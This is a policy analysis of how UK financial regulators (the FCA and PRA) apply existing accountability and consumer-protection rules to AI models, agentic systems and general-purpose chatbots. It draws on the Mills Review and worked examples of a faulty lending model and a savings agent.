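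If they repaid about as well as other customers, the extra refusals had no good reason. Perhaps the new version uses last month's income instead of the past year's, so a freelancer appears to be out of work after a quiet month. The bank should then go back to the old version or correct the new one, reconsider the applications it wrongly refused, and consider compensating people who had to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere. The update may well be right about some applicants and wrong about others.

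The manager responsible for lending, and the one responsible for model risk, would each need records to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The most useful would be:

- the model's entry in the inventory, with its version, purpose, known limits and last review
- the supplier's notice of the update, and the name of whoever decided how much testing it needed
- the results of the tests before and after, broken down by group
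- the reason for setting the alarm at five points, and who agreed to it
- the monthly figures, with the date on which somebody noticed the change and what they did next
- the analysis of whether the extra refusals had a credit reason

The reason for the five-point alarm may matter most. A manager who asked for figures by group and received a faulty report would be in a far better position than one who never asked.

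If the lender were not a bank, the Duty would still require it to monitor results by group and deal with what it found. But no equivalent of SS1/23 would direct the lender to compare the two versions first, so it might discover the problem only after refusing several thousand people.

### When the model comes from a supplier

The bank in the example is responsible for the model and the update, even though it produced neither. SS1/23 says that boards and senior managers remain ultimately responsible for model risk when they use a third party. The bank should satisfy itself that the supplier's model has passed checks as strict as the bank's own, and that the supplier's data and assumptions suit the bank's customers. It should also monitor the model using the bank's own results, since a model that works well overall across the supplier's clients may work badly for one of them.

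Banks told the PRA that they could not always get full documentation for models they buy. The PRA accepted this, noting that suppliers have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, and asked only for enough detail for the bank to validate its own use of the model. This is a reasonable compromise for the loan example, because the bank can run the new version on old applications and discover that it refuses far more freelancers, without seeing the code.

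To test each update to a supplier's model, a firm needs notice and time, so it has to get both into the contract. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small lender that buys a standard product may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. If the supplier then changes the model without warning, the lender can only look for harm afterwards.

The FCA spoke to about 140 firms during 2025. It found that they struggle to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA announced no new expectations in response. In October it warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

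A firm that cannot check a supplier's model can limit what it uses the model for or choose another one. It may also recover its losses from the supplier if the contract allows. But if a bank used such a model to refuse loans to freelancers, they would still bring their complaints to the bank.

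## Do the existing rules still work when AI acts with little human involvement?

In the loan example, people at the bank chose the model, set the alarm and could have stopped the update. Agentic AI, which carries out tasks and transactions on someone's behalf, leaves people fewer chances to step in. An agent may make thousands of decisions under instructions a person gave it months earlier. Mills cites a 2026 industry survey in which more than half of respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, mostly in limited roles and under human supervision.

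### The Treasury Committee's deadline

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. It urged them to drop their "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The MPs had heard Rusu argue for the existing rules in October 2025, and their main recommendations did not include new rules.

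The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and individual accountability, including how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. It also wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by AI, and it asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties". That would let the regulators oversee the services these companies supply to the financial sector.

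The committee cannot impose any of this. According to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, the FCA's position was that its existing rulebook is flexible enough to apply to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) records that the committee published the formal replies from the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury on 16 April. Both regulators had agreed to take some action, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. Rusu promised examples of good and poor practice in her speech five days after the replies were published.

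The MPs and the FCA both accepted the existing rules as the starting point, so they disagreed less than the criticism suggests. Their dispute was about how much the FCA should explain those rules.

### Five levels of autonomy

The Mills Review, published on 6 July, is the most detailed examination so far of whether those rules still work. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, a survey of 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts, and meetings with firms, technology companies, consumer groups and other regulators. In the survey, 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. The FCA estimates that this represents 11 million UK adults.

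Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels, each named after the role left to the human, and assesses how well each part of the regulatory framework works at each level. The table gives his examples and his assessments of the two regimes Rusu relies on and of the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities the FCA regulates and those it does not.

| Level | Human's role | Example | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty | Regulatory perimeter |
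|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises a product's terms | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| 2 | Collaborator | AI and customer compare savings accounts together | Effective | Effective | More complex |
| 3 | Consultant | AI draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Effective | Effective | Pressure emerging |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares a transfer for the customer to approve | More complex | More complex | Under pressure |
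| 5 | Observer | AI makes transfers within agreed limits and keeps a log | Under pressure | Under pressure | Possible mismatch |

Mills concludes that the framework is sound and that the FCA should adapt it rather than replace it. But he also writes that some parts will need to change if AI moves beyond level 4, and that full autonomy seems unlikely to fit the current framework. He therefore judges the framework sound for the AI most firms use today, while warning about the kind they are starting to build.

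Mills bases this judgement mainly on the opinions of the people he consulted. The survey is good evidence that customers want these products, but it cannot show whether a regulator could hold anyone to account when one fails. Mills also writes that he was proud to help build the FCA's approach through the Consumer Duty, so he is not a detached judge of it, which makes his warnings about levels 4 and 5 more persuasive.

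Those levels may not be far off. Mills cites research on the length of software tasks that AI can complete alone about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. No bank would accept that success rate for moving customers' money, but the length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

### Reasonable steps and human control

At level 5, Mills expects managers to have difficulty showing that they had meaningful control over the system. It will still be clear who is accountable, but that person will find it harder to do the job. If models are also opaque and change over time, the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice for a bad outcome.

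Suppose a bank gives 100,000 customers an AI agent that moves their spare cash into whichever savings account pays the most. The agent makes two transfers a week for each customer, or 200,000 in all. At one minute per transfer, checking them all would take staff about 3,300 hours a week, or full-time work for around 90 people. The bank checks 500 at random instead.

If one transfer in 1,000 locks away money that the customer will soon need, the agent makes 200 bad transfers a week. The weekly sample would have about a 61% chance of including none of them. Over four weeks, the chance of missing them all falls to about 14%, but by then the agent would have made 800 bad transfers.

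The manager in charge could have done better with little effort. Checking 3,000 transfers a week would take 50 hours and give a 95% chance of including at least one bad transfer in the first week, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The manager could also have barred the agent from using fixed-term accounts without asking the customer first. Control at level 5 consists mostly of decisions like these, about what the system may do and how the firm will notice when it goes wrong. A competent manager can make these decisions, and a regulator can examine them afterwards.

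But nobody has told the manager whether a 61% chance of missing the problem is acceptable, or 14%, or 5%. This uncertainty could make a cautious manager refuse to use the agent at all, and it could protect a careless one, since the regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were unreasonable. Mills suggests that better tools for testing and monitoring AI may help, and that future models may be easier to explain. But some may be harder to check. He also describes models that keep learning after launch, so the system a firm is running in June is slightly different from the one it tested in January.

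Adding human review does not necessarily solve the problem. Mills warns that reviewers can become overloaded, lack the information they need, or simply trust the machine. At level 4 a person approves every important step, but someone who approves 400 transfers a day may have little more control than someone who approves none.

### Consent and customer understanding

The Consumer Duty has a different problem, because its rules on customer understanding assume that customers are making decisions. Suppose one of the bank's customers agrees in January to let the agent find her the best rate. In June the agent puts £5,000 into a one-year account, and in July she needs the money to fix her boiler. The bank had no chance to inform her decision in June because she didn't make one.

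Mills doubts that consenting once is enough when an agent goes on acting for months. He writes that when an agent makes thousands of small decisions, firms may find it hard to show that customers understood what was happening, and customers may lose money before they know anything is wrong. Firms may also struggle to show that each customer got fair value if prices and recommendations keep changing from person to person.

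The rest of the Duty still applies. The bank could have foreseen that some customers would need their savings at short notice, and it must avoid causing foreseeable harm whether a person or an agent chose the account. It could solve much of the consent problem by asking customers to approve any transfer they cannot easily reverse, which would return those transfers to level 4. Mills expects firms to do roughly this, automating routine and reversible tasks and keeping tighter control over the rest.

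The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty probably still work when AI that a regulated firm provides acts with greater autonomy. The firm remains liable, and somebody remains in charge. But it becomes harder to prove what that person should have done and what the customer understood. Guidance could help with both.

### What the FCA published in October and November

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, drawing them from its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test new products. On the same day, Rusu said the FCA was including six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

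Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports some of the poor practice Rusu described, such as building tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or cannot do what the firm claims. These examples usefully illustrate the Consumer Duty. They add no new requirements, which is hardly a failing because the Treasury Committee had asked for guidance.

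Rundle makes the more serious complaint, that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. It appeared on 18 November under a headline about a gap in senior managers' accountability. A firm can follow the FCA's advice on assigning responsibility for AI by naming a manager for each system, but the manager will still not know how much they have to understand about the system or how many transfers to check.

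Six days later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. Companies must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others may need it later as they develop.

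Firms already inside the perimeter were told something familiar, that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). On 30 November the FCA followed this with good and poor practice for agents, saying that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA is right to concentrate on limits, since they are the main control a firm has over a system at level 5.

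By early December the FCA had met perhaps half of the committee's request, and had done so on time. Firms have examples of how the Consumer Duty applies to AI, and some specific advice about agents. On senior managers, the FCA has mostly repeated that they are responsible, which the committee already knew. A few worked cases would do much to answer the committee's request and Mills's similar one. Each could describe what a manager knew about an agent, what they asked for, and whether the FCA would have considered it enough. The FCA could still add such cases, since it has said it will keep updating its page on agents.

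### A "fundamentally new approach" without new rules

In her April speech at UK FinTech Week, three months before the Mills Review, Rusu seemed to go further than Mills did. She said that AI was challenging how people think about accountability, trust and control, and that this "demands a fundamentally new approach", but a few minutes later she said there would be no new rules.

The two statements are compatible if "approach" means how the FCA works with firms. Most of Rusu's speech was about practical help for firms. She announced more computing power for those in the AI Lab, a second intake for the FCA's testing sandbox, and a new group for AI Live Testing that included Barclays, UBS and Experian, with some of the group working on payments made by AI agents. She also described plans for "open finance", which would let customers share their financial data securely with services that could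 act on it. The rethink Rathi described in June was also about how the FCA works, with more weight on competition, collaboration and system-wide risks.

But of the three things Rusu said AI was challenging, these measures help accountability least. Faster computers and better data will help firms build agents, and testing alongside supervisors may show a few firms what the FCA considers acceptable. None of this settles who is accountable for an agent's mistake or what that person should have done. Rusu also said that consent would remain central, with customers setting their preferences and limits in advance instead of clicking "buy". Mills later found that this form of consent might not be enough.

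Rusu went further in her speech of 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). She promised that the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework for agents. It would cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has given it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable. As EconoTimes noted, she set no deadline for the framework. She also said that firms' reports of major incidents should include serious AI failures and near misses. These plans are much closer to a new approach to accountability, and the incident reports would give the FCA evidence it currently lacks.

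### AI from companies the FCA does not regulate

Everything so far assumes that a regulated firm is involved. According to the Mills Review, the regulatory perimeter comes under pressure at level 3, earlier than the two regimes Rusu relies on, because a general-purpose chatbot can influence someone's finances without carrying out a transaction.

A company needs FCA authorisation if, by way of business, it carries on a specified activity, such as advising or arranging, in relation to a specified product. This test applies whatever technology the company uses. In the FCA's view, a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation, while general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini fall outside its remit.

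Suppose a saver asks a general chatbot what to do with £20,000, and it recommends a risky fund that is unsuitable for her. She buys the fund through an investment platform. The platform is a regulated firm, but it gave her no advice and is responsible only for its own service. The chatbot's maker is not an authorised firm, so it has no senior manager under the regime, has no Statement of Responsibilities and owes her no Consumer Duty. She also cannot take a complaint about it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. She would have had all of these protections if a human adviser at a regulated firm had given her the same recommendation.

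Rusu's premise that machines have no agency applies to the chatbot as much as to a bank's lending model, and it suggests that the company behind the chatbot should answer for what the chatbot does. But her argument fails here because the premise gets its legal force from the SMCR and the Consumer Duty, which bind only firms inside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. This company is outside that perimeter, so the rules will not reach it however well the FCA applies them.

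The saver may have other remedies. General consumer law applies to technology companies, and the Competition and Markets Authority can enforce parts of it. But Mills points out that the Law Commission found that how well this law works against AI depends on the context, and that it may need reform. If the Treasury designated the chatbot's maker as a critical third party, that would not help her much, because that regime covers disruption to the financial system, not bad advice to one customer.

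In October, Rusu said that AI could blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity, and asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". She added that the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit", as Professional Adviser reported.

In support, she said that only 40% of people using AI for advice know they have no recourse if it goes wrong. The figure comes from the survey for the Mills Review, which asked consumers in general about a hypothetical case involving a general-purpose tool, so it reflects what the public knows, not only what AI users know. A separate FCA survey in July focused more closely on the people at risk, covering 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly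 believed that the FCA regulates financial information from AI.

Her caution is reasonable. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and a chatbot may be the only help many others get. If every general-purpose AI company needed authorisation, some might block financial questions, and people would lose good answers along with bad ones. A clear disclaimer would cost little and correct a mistake many people make.

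But it would correct only that mistake, and people would still have no recourse. A regulated firm could not meet the Consumer Duty just by warning customers that its advice might be wrong, and Rusu is asking unregulated companies to do less than that, voluntarily. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering support as personal as a chatbot's, so the most tailored help may come from the companies with the fewest obligations.

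Some lawyers, including Fatchett (2026) in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, dispute the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett accepts that there are real legal complications. If he is right, the companies that provide the AI are already operating inside the perimeter without permission, so Parliament need not extend it to cover them. The FCA could then require them to seek authorisation or stop giving regulated advice. Until they were authorised, though, they would still have no senior managers for the FCA to hold to account.

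Agents may be easier to bring under the rules than chatbots, because arranging a loan usually needs authorisation, while discussing one might only be giving information. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the main news in the November statement was that technology companies could come within financial regulation as their products start to borrow, pay and invest for people. Rusu's argument would apply in full to a company that obtained authorisation, because it would have to appoint senior managers and, where it served retail customers, follow the Consumer Duty.

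A company could try to avoid this by having its agent choose a product and leaving a regulated partner to complete the transaction. The partner would be responsible for carrying out the instruction properly, but the company whose agent made the choice might remain outside the FCA's perimeter. Mills worries about this kind of arrangement, especially if AI companies start to earn money from referrals or paid placement. He recommended that the FCA review general-purpose AI outside the perimeter within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. The FCA would then decide whether to revise its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. In the longer term, he wanted it to consider asking for stronger powers over companies outside the perimeter.

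The FCA appears to have narrowed those choices already. *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said on 22 October that it would not advocate changes to the law on AI. The FCA cannot change the perimeter, because the Treasury defines it in legislation. Without a change in the law, the FCA can explain where the perimeter lies and act against companies that cross it, but it cannot give the saver with the wrong fund a claim against a company that stays outside it.
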